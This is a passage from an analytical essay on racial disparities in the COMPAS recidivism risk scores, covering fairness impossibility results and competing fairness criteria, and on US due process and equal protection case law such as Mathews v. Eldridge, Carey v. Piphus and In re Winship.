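| 1 − FNR, share of rearrested people labelled higher risk | 0.720 | 0.523 | 1.38 |
| Product: the false-positive rate | 0.448 | 0.235 | 1.91 |

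The last column divides the racial gap in false-positive rates into three parts. The higher base rate among black defendants alone would make their false-positive rate 1.63 times the white rate. Among defendants who were rearrested, COMPAS labeled a larger share of black than white defendants higher-risk, which widens the gap. Its higher-risk labels were correct slightly more often for black defendants, which narrows the gap. With Barenstein's corrected base rates, 1.63 becomes 1.73.

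The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for a judge's guesses as much as for software. If the PPV is the same for both groups and the base rates differ, the groups can have the same false-positive rate or the same false-negative rate, but not both. Suppose COMPAS had equal PPVs and still missed 48 percent of the white defendants whom police rearrested. Equal false-positive rates would then require it to miss 68 percent of the black defendants whom police rearrested.

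The county could instead equalise both error rates and give up equal PPVs. If COMPAS had its overall false-positive rate of 32 percent and false-negative rate of 37 percent in each group, higher-risk labels would be correct for 67 percent of the black defendants who received them and 56 percent of the white defendants. A judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same label differently according to race, even though the reform was meant to remove racial bias.

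Chouldechova also shows that if a higher-risk label adds a fixed amount to a defendant's penalty, the average penalties of harmless black and harmless white defendants differ by that amount multiplied by the difference in their false-positive rates. If the label added 30 days in jail, harmless black defendants in Broward County would spend about six days longer in jail on average than harmless white defendants, even though the label is about equally reliable for both groups.

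### The theorem and its two exceptions

The identity applies to labels, so one might hope to escape it by dropping the cutoff and giving judges the scores themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this does not help. They treated each score as a probability and considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** of the people in each group with a score of, say, 0.3, police rearrest 30 percent.
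- **Balance for the negative class:** people whom police do not rearrest have the same average score in each group.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people whom police do rearrest have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions extend error-rate equality to scores that have no cutoff. The theorem is that a method can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or the groups have equal base rates.

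Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members whom police rearrest. Let x be the average score of the members whom police do not rearrest, and y the average score of those whom they do. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p. Rearranged, this gives x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). If x and y are the same in both groups, the base rates must therefore be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where everyone whom police will rearrest has a score of 1 and everyone else has a score of 0. Then y = 1 and x = 0, so the division by 1 − y is undefined.

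The two groups of 50 people from the definition of calibration illustrate the conflict. If we replace each label with its rearrest rate, the scores are calibrated, but people who are not rearrested have an average score of 0.36 in group A and 0.30 in group B.

Neither exception is much help in practice. Where base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, but that tool would be useless for deciding whom to release. Perfect prediction would satisfy every demand in this dispute, including Citron's, but COMPAS, with an AUC of about 0.7, is far from perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a method that nearly meets all three conditions must come close to one of the exceptions. Both results hold regardless of how the scores are produced, so a county could not avoid the conflict by returning to judges' own estimates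 of risk. The theorem does not determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues made no recommendation.

*New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart 2024) proposes a condition weaker than calibration, called Spanning. Every calibrated score satisfies Spanning, but unlike calibration, Spanning is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. Whether the impossibility result rules out a fair score therefore depends on how much of calibration one thinks fairness requires.

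### Separate thresholds for black and white defendants

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated how much equal false-positive rates would have reduced public safety in Broward County. They first proved a general result about a court that may detain a fixed number of people and wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible. With no other constraint, the court should detain everyone whose risk is above a single threshold. If it must also equalise false-positive rates across races, its best policy is a separate threshold for each race. Under any policy without thresholds, the court would be detaining some people while releasing riskier people of the same race, and it could prevent more violent crime by swapping them.

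The simulation used a new model, built from ProPublica's data on 3,377 black and white defendants, to estimate each defendant's risk of arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model used all the available information except race, and its AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. In the simulation, 30 percent of defendants were detained, the same share that COMPAS had rated medium or high risk. The results were averaged over 100 random splits of the data.

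With a single threshold, the court would detain 40 percent of black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among defendants whom police did not arrest for a violent crime, it would detain 32 and 14 percent. Separate thresholds that equalised these false-positive rates led to an estimated 7 percent more violent crime by released defendants, and 14 percent of the people detained were low risk, meaning the single threshold would have released them. Requiring equal detention rates for both races raised these estimates to 9 percent more violent crime and 17 percent of detainees at low risk.

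Equalising the rates also increased the total number of harmless people detained in the simulation. The court always detains 30 percent of defendants, so for each additional future violent offender it releases, it detains one more harmless person. A county willing to detain fewer people could have raised the threshold for black defendants and left the threshold for white defendants unchanged. That would have reduced both the disparity and the number of harmless detainees, but it would also have released more people who went on to commit violent crimes. The simulation did not allow this option because it fixed the detention rate at 30 percent.

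These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and their exact size is doubtful. The simulation counts detention as preventing any violent crime within two years, although most pretrial detention is much shorter. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also required two full years of follow-up only for people with no violent arrest, so the simulated rate of violent crime is probably too high. Barenstein later identified the same asymmetry in ProPublica's file. The direction of the result follows from the proof and does not depend on these details.

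They also used invented data to show that a single threshold can produce unequal false-positive rates even when two groups have the same average risk, simply because one group has more people at the high end. Closing the gap in base rates would make equal error rates possible but would not guarantee them.

### Whether unequal rates wrong anyone

This mathematics does not show that unequal false-positive rates are unfair. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that they are not, because equal rates do not matter in themselves. On his view, a fair procedure sets a threshold that gives proper weight to the harm of each kind of mistake. Calibration matters because a score that overstates the risk of black defendants has the same effect as a lower threshold for detaining them.

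Long's main example is a teacher who grades two discussion sections. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, two of them to A papers, and 20 Bs in section 2, four of them to A papers, so 80 percent of the Bs are correct in both sections. The false-positive rate, the share of A papers that get a B, is 2 in 20 in section 1 and 4 in 10 in section 2. Filbert, who wrote an A paper in section 2 and got a B, complains that his section made him four times as likely to be graded wrongly. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in section 1, because the teacher would have treated him the same way there. Long argues that nobody can complain that a disparity is unfair if it gives nobody a reason to prefer being in the other group.

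Long is right that moving sections would not help Filbert, who would take his paper with him. But the 20 percent risk of error that Long gives Filbert in either section is a false discovery rate, the chance that a B is wrong. Before grading, an A paper had a 10 percent chance of a B in section 1 and a 40 percent chance in section 2. With the same teacher and rubric, these chances can differ only if the A papers in section 2 look more like B papers. The corresponding question in Broward County is why the records of harmless black defendants look more like those of people whom police rearrest. If part of the reason is that police arrested these defendants more readily for the same conduct, they have a complaint. Long accepts that complaint but classes it as miscalibration, because the scores would then overstate their risk of reoffending.

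He also imagines a county that gives money to everyone at high risk of rearrest. Equalising the false-positive rates would mean setting a higher bar for black defendants and refusing some of them money that equally risky white defendants received. This is a good objection to treating error-rate equality as a universal rule. It is less damaging to Citron, who was concerned with false accusations, because a principle limited to mistakes that harm people would not apply to a cash payment.

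Brian Hedden reached a similar conclusion in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagined people who each hold a coin with a known bias, and a predictor that uses that bias as the probability of heads. If people with different coins are in different rooms, the error rates differ between the rooms, yet the predictor has treated nobody unfairly. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that she wrote with three colleagues. They object that a coin's bias is a fact about that coin, whereas most predictions about people rest on data about other, similar people. Statistical criteria that are unnecessary for coins may therefore still matter for risk scores, but the reply does not settle which criteria those scores should meet.

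In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), law professor Deborah Hellman argued that calibration bears on what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does. In her view, a difference between groups in the balance of false positives and false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness but is not unfair in itself.

A hypothetical case from Corbett-Davies and colleagues shows why such a warning sign is useful. An official wants to release every white defendant. The official detains anyone whose estimated risk of reoffending is above 30 percent, and 20 percent of defendants of each race will reoffend. The official uses arrest records to sort black defendants into groups with risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but ignores white defendants' records and assigns them all a risk of 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for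 everyone, yet the official detains no white defendants. If a fifth of the black defendants are in the 40 percent group, the false-positive rate is 15 percent for black defendants and zero for white defendants. The base rates are equal, so they cannot explain the gap, and an investigator would have good reason to look further. In Broward County the base rates differ, which makes the same evidence much weaker.

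Other critics think comparing error rates misses the main problem. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), Sandra Mayson argued that any method of prediction projects past inequality into the future, so adjusting the errors leaves the source of the disparity in place. Aziz Huq, in *Racial Equity in Algorithmic Criminal Justice* (2019), proposed asking whether a system's burdens on black people and their communities outweigh its benefits to them. Long likewise allows that detention may do more harm to black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher threshold for detaining them. But that argument depends on the harm of detention, and there is no reason to expect that threshold to equalise the false-positive rates.

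Castro argues in *Just Machines* that neither equal false-positive rates nor calibration is necessary or sufficient for fairness. Both concern only whether a rule is applied equally and impartially, and a rule applied that way can still rely on unjust arrests. This is a fair criticism of calibration as COMPAS's defenders used it, because they tested it against rearrest.

Marcello Di Bello and Collin O'Neil came closest to combining Citron's two complaints. In *Profile Evidence, Fairness, and the Risks of Mistaken Convictions* (2020), they argued that innocent defendants have a right not to face a higher risk of mistaken conviction than other innocent defendants facing similar charges. They used this right to explain why courts should not admit evidence that a defendant merely fits the statistical profile of an offender. The right protects innocent people, as the demand for fewer false positives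 does, and it concerns how their risks compare, as error-rate equality does. If it applied to risk labels, a harmless black defendant in Broward County could object to a 45 percent risk of a higher-risk label when a harmless white defendant faced 23 percent.

Long replies that if an organiser knows 150 people are all fit for a trip but has room for only 120, fairness requires a lottery with equal odds. A judge, however, does not know which defendants are harmless, and so can equalise their odds only by using different thresholds for people who appear equally risky. Di Bello and O'Neil's principle also permits levelling down, since raising every innocent person's risk to the same level would satisfy it. In criminal trials, the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt limits everyone's risk of mistaken conviction. Risk scores have no comparable limit, so equal exposure alone would not give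 harmless defendants much protection.

### The argument that equality need not cost accuracy

Corbett-Davies and colleagues used arrests to measure the downside of equal false-positive rates. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrests are the wrong measure because they are a racially biased record of crime. A model that predicts arrests less accurately may therefore predict reoffending as well or better. They also cite research suggesting that several equally accurate models almost always exist for a given problem. If so, a developer may be able to find a less discriminatory model without losing accuracy.

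They first looked for racial bias in 60,789 COMPAS scores. Using weighting, matching and a machine-learning method, the causal forest, they compared black defendants with otherwise similar people and estimated that the black defendants' scores were 12 to 19 percent higher. They interpret this as an effect of race itself. They mention criminal history among the things held constant, but their list of variables has no count of earlier arrests or convictions, so some of the difference may reflect criminal records.

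Next they trained models on the COMPAS scores, with and without fairness constraints. One constraint required the model to label equal shares of black and other defendants low risk. It reduced the model's accuracy from 76 to 53 percent for black defendants and from 82 to 78 percent for others. "Accuracy" here means agreement with COMPAS's labels, so the drop does not show that the model became worse at predicting crime.

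To find out, they compared the labels with rearrests in a file that corrected the error Barenstein had found. The article is inconsistent about whether a "positive" prediction means high or low risk. Its counts make sense if "positive" means low risk, because they then imply that 42 percent of the black defendants were rearrested, close to Barenstein's 43 percent. The results below use that reading and cover 621 black and 623 other defendants. Each constrained model is compared with its own unconstrained model.

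| Model | Harmless people labelled high risk (black / other) | Rearrested people labelled low risk (black / other) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the equal-shares constraint | 63 / 27 | 107 / 124 | 74.2% |
| With the equal-shares constraint | 2 / 1 | 250 / 171 | 65.9% |
| Without the equal-error-rates constraint | 96 / 45 | 62 / 89 | 76.5% |
| With the equal-error-rates constraint | 27 / 12 | 133 / 128 | 75.9% |

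The equal-shares model produces almost no false positives because it labelled only 14 black defendants and 9 others high risk, out of 1,244 people. Labelling everyone low risk would have been 64.5 percent accurate, so the model is barely better than having no tool.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai would reply that these accuracy figures rely on biased arrests. Their argument can be tested roughly. The constraint removed 87 wrong high-risk labels, but it also removed the high-risk label from 190 people whom police rearrested. If the constraint did not make predictions of reoffending less accurate, at least 52 of those 190 people must have committed no new crime. That is possible, but the article has no data on it. Much of its evidence is that police arrest black people more often than white people for the same conduct. If so, many white offenders escape arrest, and a more accurate model would label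 more white defendants high risk, whereas the equal-shares model labels fewer people high risk in both groups.

The equal-error-rates model gives the article's thesis better support. It reduced the number of harmless people labelled high risk from 141 to 39 while overall accuracy hardly changed, even with rearrest as the measure. It also missed 110 more people whom police rearrested, so whether it is an improvement depends on how heavily false positives are weighed against false negatives. It did not equalise the false-positive rates, which fell from 27 to 8 percent for black defendants and from 10 to 3 percent for others. The ratio between them rose slightly, from 2.6 to 2.8. A likely reason is that the model learned to equalise errors against COMPAS's labels rather than against rearrest. The result is good evidence that a tool can produce far fewer false positives with little loss of overall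 accuracy. A county might get much the same result by raising the cutoff for everyone, but the article does not make that comparison.

### Tolerating a small difference

Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, propose a compromise between requiring exactly equal error rates and imposing no constraint. A designer assigns a weight to each false positive and each false negative, then minimises the weighted total of errors while keeping the difference between groups' error rates within a tolerance, such as five percentage points. This allows more models than exact equality does, so the chosen model can be more accurate. The designer must also state how bad each kind of error is.

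Their constraint applies to false-negative rates, so it would limit racial differences in how often a tool misses people who go on to be rearrested. Defendants who are not rearrested could still be labelled higher risk at very different rates depending on their race. The formula they print for the proposal also has no penalty for false positives, although their abstract describes a weighted loss. Taken literally, the formula would favour labelling everybody higher risk, since that makes the false-negative rate zero in every group.

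If Broward County applied the five-point tolerance to false-positive rates instead, it could comply by labelling 244 more harmless white defendants higher risk, compared with 318 under exact equality. It could also comply by no longer labelling 295 harmless black defendants higher risk. The tolerance allows less levelling down than exact equality does, but a county would still need a separate reason to choose the second option.

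Wu and colleagues have not tested the proposal on data, and they raise a serious objection to it. Designers usually know in advance which group will have the higher error rate, so a five-point allowance could become a permanent disadvantage for black defendants. If designers instead used it to give black defendants the lower rate, that would be a form of affirmative action, which Wu and colleagues expect to cause significant legal controversy.

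## Mathews v. Eldridge: what due process is for

The first premise of the accuracy argument is that due process exists to secure accuracy. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid the federal government and the states to take a person's life, liberty or property "without due process of law". Neither amendment defines the phrase, so judges have had to decide what process is due and why. The decision closest to the premise is the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). It concerned disability benefits, but courts have since applied the test it set out to many other kinds of decision.

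### How Eldridge lost his benefits

George Eldridge began receiving Social Security disability benefits in June 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. Doctors later found that he also had diabetes. In March 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, and he answered that he was no better. The agency then obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that his disability seemed to have ended. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence that he was disabled. His benefits stopped after July 1972.

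Eldridge could have asked the agency to reconsider and then gone before an administrative law judge, with a lawyer if he wished. If he had won, the government would have paid him everything it had withheld. But people in his position waited more than a year after the cutoff for a decision. He sued instead, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before the payments stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court had given welfare recipients that right, and two lower courts thought Eldridge should have it too. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two.

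### Three factors

Justice Powell, writing for the majority, said that a court deciding what process is due should generally consider three factors:

1. the private interest that the government's action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that additional safeguards would require.

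Eldridge's private interest was in uninterrupted income. The majority accepted that a wrongful cutoff could cause hardship, but thought disabled workers would usually need the money less than welfare recipients did, because disability benefits are not based on financial need. On the second factor, it reasoned that these decisions rest mainly on doctors' reports, which a hearing would do little to improve. Recipients could also see their files and respond in writing before their benefits ended. On the third, the majority expected almost everyone to demand a hearing if payments continued until it took place.

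Much of the opinion's reasoning fits a simple comparison, although the opinion contains no formula. Suppose a safeguard costs C per case and lowers the chance of a wrongful deprivation by d, and that each wrongful deprivation does harm H. The safeguard is worth having if d × H is greater than C. Powell added that the case involved more than this kind of weighing, and that officials' good-faith judgement about their own procedures deserved substantial weight.

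The value of d was in dispute because, as in the argument over COMPAS, people divided by different totals. The parties and their supporters gave rates of reversal on appeal from 3.3 to 58.6 percent. The 58.6 percent rate covered only reconsidered decisions that people had appealed, while the 3.3 percent rate also included people who had never appealed. If an earlier hearing would correct 3.3 percent of cutoffs, the government would have to hold about 30 hearings to prevent one mistake, compared with fewer than two at 58.6 percent. The majority gave neither figure much weight, partly because people could submit new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available.

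### How far the test supports the premise

The second factor supports the accuracy argument. Powell wrote that the rules of procedural due process "are shaped by the risk of error inherent in the truthfinding process", and he valued a hearing largely for the mistakes it would prevent. But the factor covers only wrongful deprivations. Paying benefits to someone who is no longer disabled is also a mistake, but *Mathews* counts it as an expense under the third factor. A test of overall accuracy would have counted both mistakes under the same factor.

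However, the test doesn't entitle anyone to the most accurate procedure available. Powell wrote that at some point the cost of another safeguard may outweigh its benefit, and the money may come "out of the pockets of the deserving". The majority also judged the risk of error over "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", so a procedure can satisfy the Constitution and still fail a particular person. Justice Brennan's dissent noted that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridge family's home and a creditor had repossessed their furniture, so Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

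The majority may also have been too optimistic about the error rate. Kubitschek's *A Re-evaluation of Mathews v. Eldridge in Light of Administrative Shortcomings* accepts the three-factor test but argues that it should have led to the opposite result. Kubitschek, a law professor who had represented hundreds of claimants, objects above all to nonacquiescence, in which the Social Security Administration obeyed an appeal court's ruling in the case at hand but ignored it in similar ones. This practice contradicts the majority's assumption that officials decide cases faithfully. Kubitschek also cites studies for Congress in which two adjudicators agreed about the same case only slightly more than a quarter of the time. That figure is hard to believe for a yes-or-no decision, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. In 1983 Congress gave people in Eldridge's position what the Court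 had refused him, letting recipients keep their benefits until a hearing, at first as a temporary measure.

Under *Mathews*, a defendant could argue that a better risk assessment tool, or a check on the existing one, would prevent enough needless detention to justify its cost. The defendant's private interest would be stronger than Eldridge's, because jail is a far greater loss than a delayed benefit payment. But an error rate of 40 percent would not be enough to decide the case, because the court would still have to consider what the alternative was, how many errors it would prevent and how much it would cost.

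### One dollar for a justified suspension

Two years later, in *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court considered what a person denied due process can still claim when the decision was correct. Jarius Piphus was a first-year student at a Chicago high school when the principal saw him outdoors with an irregularly shaped cigarette and believed he smelled marijuana. Piphus denied smoking marijuana, but the school suspended him for 20 days. When his family met school officials a few days later, the officials explained the suspension but did not reconsider whether he was guilty. In a second case, a Chicago elementary school suspended Silas Brisco, a sixth-grader, for wearing an earring. The principal had banned earrings for boys as a sign of gang membership, but Brisco said his was a symbol of black pride. Neither boy had a proper hearing before he was suspended.

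Powell again wrote for the Court, and one of his sentences could sum up the accuracy argument. Due process rules protect people from the "mistaken or unjustified deprivation of life, liberty, or property", not from deprivation itself. The two adjectives cover different complaints. Piphus disputed a fact. Brisco was plainly wearing the earring, but he disputed its meaning and whether the school had good reason to punish him for it. A hearing can matter in a case like Brisco's even if every factual finding is correct.

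The remedy is harder to reconcile with the premise. The Court held that even if both suspensions turned out to be justified, the boys were entitled to damages of up to one dollar, because the right to due process is "absolute" and does not depend on whether the claimant was right. If due process served only accuracy, a justified suspension would have left nothing to remedy. The small sum doesn't show that the other purposes of due process matter little, because it was a token recognition of the right, not an estimate of harm. The boys could recover more if they proved that the lack of a hearing had itself caused them distress, even if the suspensions were justified.

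In *Marshall v. Jerrico, Inc.* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court explicitly named a second purpose of due process. Jerrico managed about 40 restaurants, where federal investigators had found more than 150 violations of child labour laws. A regional official fined the company $103,000, including $84,500 for wilful violations. An administrative law judge found that the violations had occurred but were not wilful, and cut the fine to $18,500. Jerrico then argued that the system was biased because the fines went towards the enforcement agency's costs.

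Justice Marshall wrote that an impartial tribunal serves both "central concerns" of due process, preventing mistaken or unjustified deprivations and letting the people affected take part in the decision. He added that the neutrality requirement can exclude judges who have no actual bias and would do their best to be fair, because justice must also appear to be done. Accuracy alone does not easily explain why such judges should be excluded. Redish and McCall (2018) go further in *Due Process Free Expression and the Administrative State*, calling a neutral adjudicator by far the most important part of fair procedure. *Adjudicatory Independence* (1986) argues that a neutral adjudicator is part of the minimum every due process hearing must meet.

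Jerrico nevertheless lost. The Court held that the regional official acted like a prosecutor, who need not be as neutral as a judge. The fines also came to less than one percent of the agency's budget, and nobody's salary depended on them. The distinction between accuser and judge bears on Citron's phrase "falsely accused". In *Jerrico*, the official's charge of wilfulness accounted for more than four fifths of the fine, and it failed at the hearing. Due process chiefly guards against mistaken judgments. It can tolerate many mistaken accusations if the accused has a fair chance to answer them before anyone imposes the loss.

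### Why a criminal trial does not maximise accuracy

A criminal trial accepts less accuracy in order to prevent false accusations, though Citron treated the two as one aim. The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) is an example. A New York family court found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning proof that the theft was more likely than not. The judge acknowledged that the evidence might not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, as a criminal trial requires, and sent the boy to a training school for 18 months, with possible extensions to a total of six years. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that due process requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt whenever the state accuses an adult or a child of a crime.

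Justice Harlan explained the reasoning in a separate opinion. No court can be certain about past events, so some verdicts will be wrong, and the standard of proof affects which side those errors favour. A lower standard frees fewer guilty people and convicts more innocent ones. In a civil suit over money, a mistake in favour of either side is about equally bad. In a criminal trial, he wrote, convicting an innocent person is "far worse" than acquitting a guilty one.

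The English jurist William Blackstone had put a number on this judgement in the 1760s, when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we read his ten as meaning that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, we can calculate a threshold for conviction. Let p be the probability that the accused is guilty. The expected harm is 10 × (1 − p) from convicting and p from acquitting, so convicting is better only when p is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent, which is the preponderance standard.

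Suppose 100 people stand trial. The evidence makes guilt 95 percent likely for 40 of them, 70 percent likely for another 40, and 20 percent likely for the remaining 20. If these probabilities are right, 70 of the 100 are guilty.

| Result | Convict above 50% | Convict above 91% |
|---|---|---|
| People convicted | 80 | 40 |
| Innocent people convicted | 14 | 2 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 4 | 32 |
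| Overall accuracy | 82% | 66% |
| Share of convictions that are correct | 82.5% | 95% |
| Total cost at ten to one | 144 | 52 |

The higher standard makes 16 more verdicts wrong, but by Blackstone's weighting it is still much better because it spares 12 innocent people. Blackstone's ratio weighs the two kinds of error and does not predict how many of each will occur. Here the higher standard acquits 16 guilty people for each innocent person it convicts. Judges do not use a figure such as 91 percent, and Harlan called the two standards "quantitatively imprecise", but whatever the exact number, a higher standard trades more wrongful acquittals for fewer wrongful convictions.

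The criminal standard is partly about accuracy. In *Ivan v. City of New York* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Winship* rule to earlier convictions because the rule's major purpose was to correct a defect in how trials find the truth. The table shows a sense in which that is right. The higher standard makes convictions more reliable, which in the vocabulary of risk scores means a higher positive predictive value, and it lowers the false-positive rate. However, it also makes verdicts as a whole less accurate.

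Citron's remark is therefore more convincing if her second phrase explains the first. In a criminal trial, accuracy means that the state should rarely punish the innocent, whereas in a civil suit it means making as few mistakes as possible. The difference matters for COMPAS, because a developer who maximises overall accuracy implicitly treats a false positive and a false negative as equally bad.

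*Winship* does not by itself extend this weighting to risk scores. The Court relied on two harms of conviction, the loss of liberty and the stigma of a finding of guilt. It also wanted the public to be confident that courts do not condemn innocent people, which is a reason for the higher standard of proof apart from the number of errors it prevents. Pretrial detention involves a loss of liberty, but a risk score is not a finding that the person committed a crime. *United States v. Salerno* addressed whether the same caution applies to detention based on predicted danger.

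### Dignity, participation and the right to be heard

Critics of *Mathews* argued that the majority had overlooked what a hearing does for the person who receives it. In an article published the same year, subtitled *Three Factors in Search of a Theory of Value*, the law professor Jerry Mashaw objected that the test treats procedure as a means of increasing social welfare. Courts applying the test consider how many mistakes a hearing would prevent and what it would cost, but not other values such as dignity, equality and respect for tradition. When an official takes something important from people without hearing them, they can feel powerless and lose self-respect, even if the official was right.

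Laurence Tribe, in *American Constitutional Law* (1978), distinguished the right to be heard and told the reasons for a decision from the right to a different result. He argued that treating someone as a person rather than a thing requires at least consulting them about what will happen to them. This view naturally explains the one-dollar award in *Carey*. The school wronged Piphus by suspending him without listening to him, whether or not he deserved the suspension.

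Under a theory based on dignity, it is hard to determine how much procedure is enough. An official can consult someone politely and then decide carelessly, and most defendants would probably accept less courtesy in exchange for a lower risk of wrongful imprisonment. Concern about mistakes explains the elaborate rules of a criminal trial much better than dignity does, since it isn't obvious why dignity should require more than a short conversation.

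### Dworkin's middle position

In *Principle, Policy, Procedure* (1981), Ronald Dworkin argues that innocent people do not have a right to the most accurate trial possible. A society that spent whatever it took to avoid wrongful convictions would have too little left for hospitals, schools and roads. But he also thinks it would be wrong to treat an innocent person's conviction as just another social harm to be weighed against the savings from cheaper trials.

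Dworkin's solution is to divide the harm of a wrongful conviction into two parts. The bare harm is the suffering, lost years and lost income, which a guilty prisoner also bears. The moral harm is the injustice of punishing someone who did nothing wrong. It exists even if nobody discovers the mistake, and a calculation that counts only suffering and money will miss it. Dworkin concluded that people have a right to procedures that give moral harm its proper weight, and that weigh it consistently from one trial to the next. But he thought that no saving could justify deliberately convicting someone known to be innocent.

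This position fits the law better than the slogan that due process is for accuracy. It allows for limits on expense, as in *Mathews*, and for weighting errors unequally, as in *Winship*. Under it, defendants have no right to the most accurate risk assessment tool on the market, but they could object if a county chose its cutoff score by counting jail beds and future crimes and gave no weight to the injustice of jailing harmless people. Dworkin's argument therefore supports the third premise of the accuracy argument, about the weight of each error, more than it supports the first. Because he was concerned with punishment for past acts, his argument also leaves open how much moral harm a wrong prediction does.

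### Solum's combination

In *Procedural Justice* (2004), Lawrence Solum proposed two principles. One requires a meaningful opportunity to participate, and the other requires procedures that make correct outcomes as likely as is reasonable given their costs. He gave participation its own principle because any affordable procedure will sometimes produce wrong judgments, which people must still obey. Accuracy cannot explain why they should obey an inaccurate judgment. Solum argued that a person has reason to accept a mistaken judgment as legitimate only after a fair chance to take part in the proceeding, in person or through a representative.

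Solum wrote mainly about civil litigation, but the point also applies to bail. Even with a better tool, judges who rely on risk scores will detain some people needlessly. A real opportunity to contest the decision might give those people a reason to accept it, which a lower error rate does not. Participation would then require at least that defendants learn what information went into the score, which was part of the dispute in *State v. Loomis*.

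### The best reply for the accuracy view

A defender of the first premise can explain much of this without giving up the premise. People usually know more about their own lives than officials do, so letting them speak is a good way to find mistakes. Neutral judges make fewer mistakes than biased ones. The right to a hearing has to cover the guilty as well as the innocent because nobody knows who is guilty until the hearing is over, and officials who could skip it whenever they felt sure would often be wrong. On this account, the dollar in *Carey* helps enforce a rule that prevents mistakes over the long run. Procedures can also exist to prevent mistakes even when spending on them is limited, just as a hospital exists to heal people on a limited budget.

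This reply shows that participation and accuracy rarely conflict in practice. It runs into difficulty if an agency could decide from the file alone and be right exactly as often as after a hearing. On the accuracy view, the people affected would lose nothing if the agency abolished hearings. Tribe and Solum would say that they had lost something important, and the two "central concerns" in *Jerrico* suggest that the Supreme Court would agree. The case is not far-fetched, since the majority in *Mathews* believed that written review of medical evidence was nearly as reliable as a hearing. The majority still insisted on notice and a chance to reply, and called these the "essence" of due process.

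Citron's phrase "whole point" is therefore an overstatement, but her argument needs only the weaker claim that preventing mistaken deprivations is a central purpose of due process. All of these decisions support that claim. It makes the number of false positives a serious consideration, but it doesn't show that courts should avoid them above all else. A court must still weigh that number against cost, and considering it does not replace the defendant's right to answer.

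### Racial disparity and equal protection

Citron also objected that the errors were "skewed against a subordinated group". That complaint falls mainly under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids a state to deny any person "the equal protection of the laws". An equal protection claim about a rule that does not mention race requires proof of a discriminatory purpose, while a due process claim does not require proof that anyone meant harm. Eldridge had to show only that the agency's procedure was inadequate.

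The Supreme Court set out that requirement in *Washington v. Davis*, decided a few months after *Mathews*. Black applicants to the police force in Washington, DC, failed a written test about four times as often as white applicants. The Court held that such a disparity can be evidence of a discriminatory purpose but does not usually prove one by itself. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a case about sex discrimination, it added that officials must have chosen the policy at least partly because of its unequal effect. Knowing that the policy would have that effect is not enough.

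*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987) shows how demanding this is in criminal justice. Warren McCleskey, a black man whom a Georgia jury had sentenced to death for killing a white police officer, relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. In that study, after allowing for other factors, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high when the victim was white. The Court assumed that the study was sound but still ruled against McCleskey because he had not shown that anyone involved in his own case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

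A challenge based on ProPublica's false-positive rates of 45 and 23 percent would face the same obstacle. COMPAS has no question about race, and unequal error rates can arise without any intent to harm black defendants. A county that used separate thresholds by race to equalise the rates would be in a weaker legal position than one that left them unequal, because it would be openly classifying people by race. Courts apply strict scrutiny to such classifications, which means the government must show that they are narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

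Due process might still help a black defendant in Broward County, but on different grounds. The defendant could argue that a 45 percent chance of a higher-risk label is too great a risk of error for any harmless person, and that a better procedure would reduce it at a reasonable cost. The rate for white defendants would be useful evidence that a lower rate is possible, but the claim would not depend on it, and a county could satisfy the claim while leaving the racial gap in place.

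## United States v. Salerno: whether a wrong prediction is a false accusation

The second premise of the accuracy argument is that labelling a harmless person high risk is like accusing an innocent one. If so, the caution that *In re Winship* requires before a conviction should also apply to detention for danger. Dershowitz (1973) noted that no Supreme Court decision had directly settled whether the state may confine someone because of a prediction. The main decision on that question is now *United States v. Salerno* (1987), which considered the Bail Reform Act of 1984. The Act allowed federal judges to jail people before trial if they were judged dangerous, even if they were certain to return to court. Nobody had to prove first that they had committed a crime.

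### The case against Salerno and Cafaro

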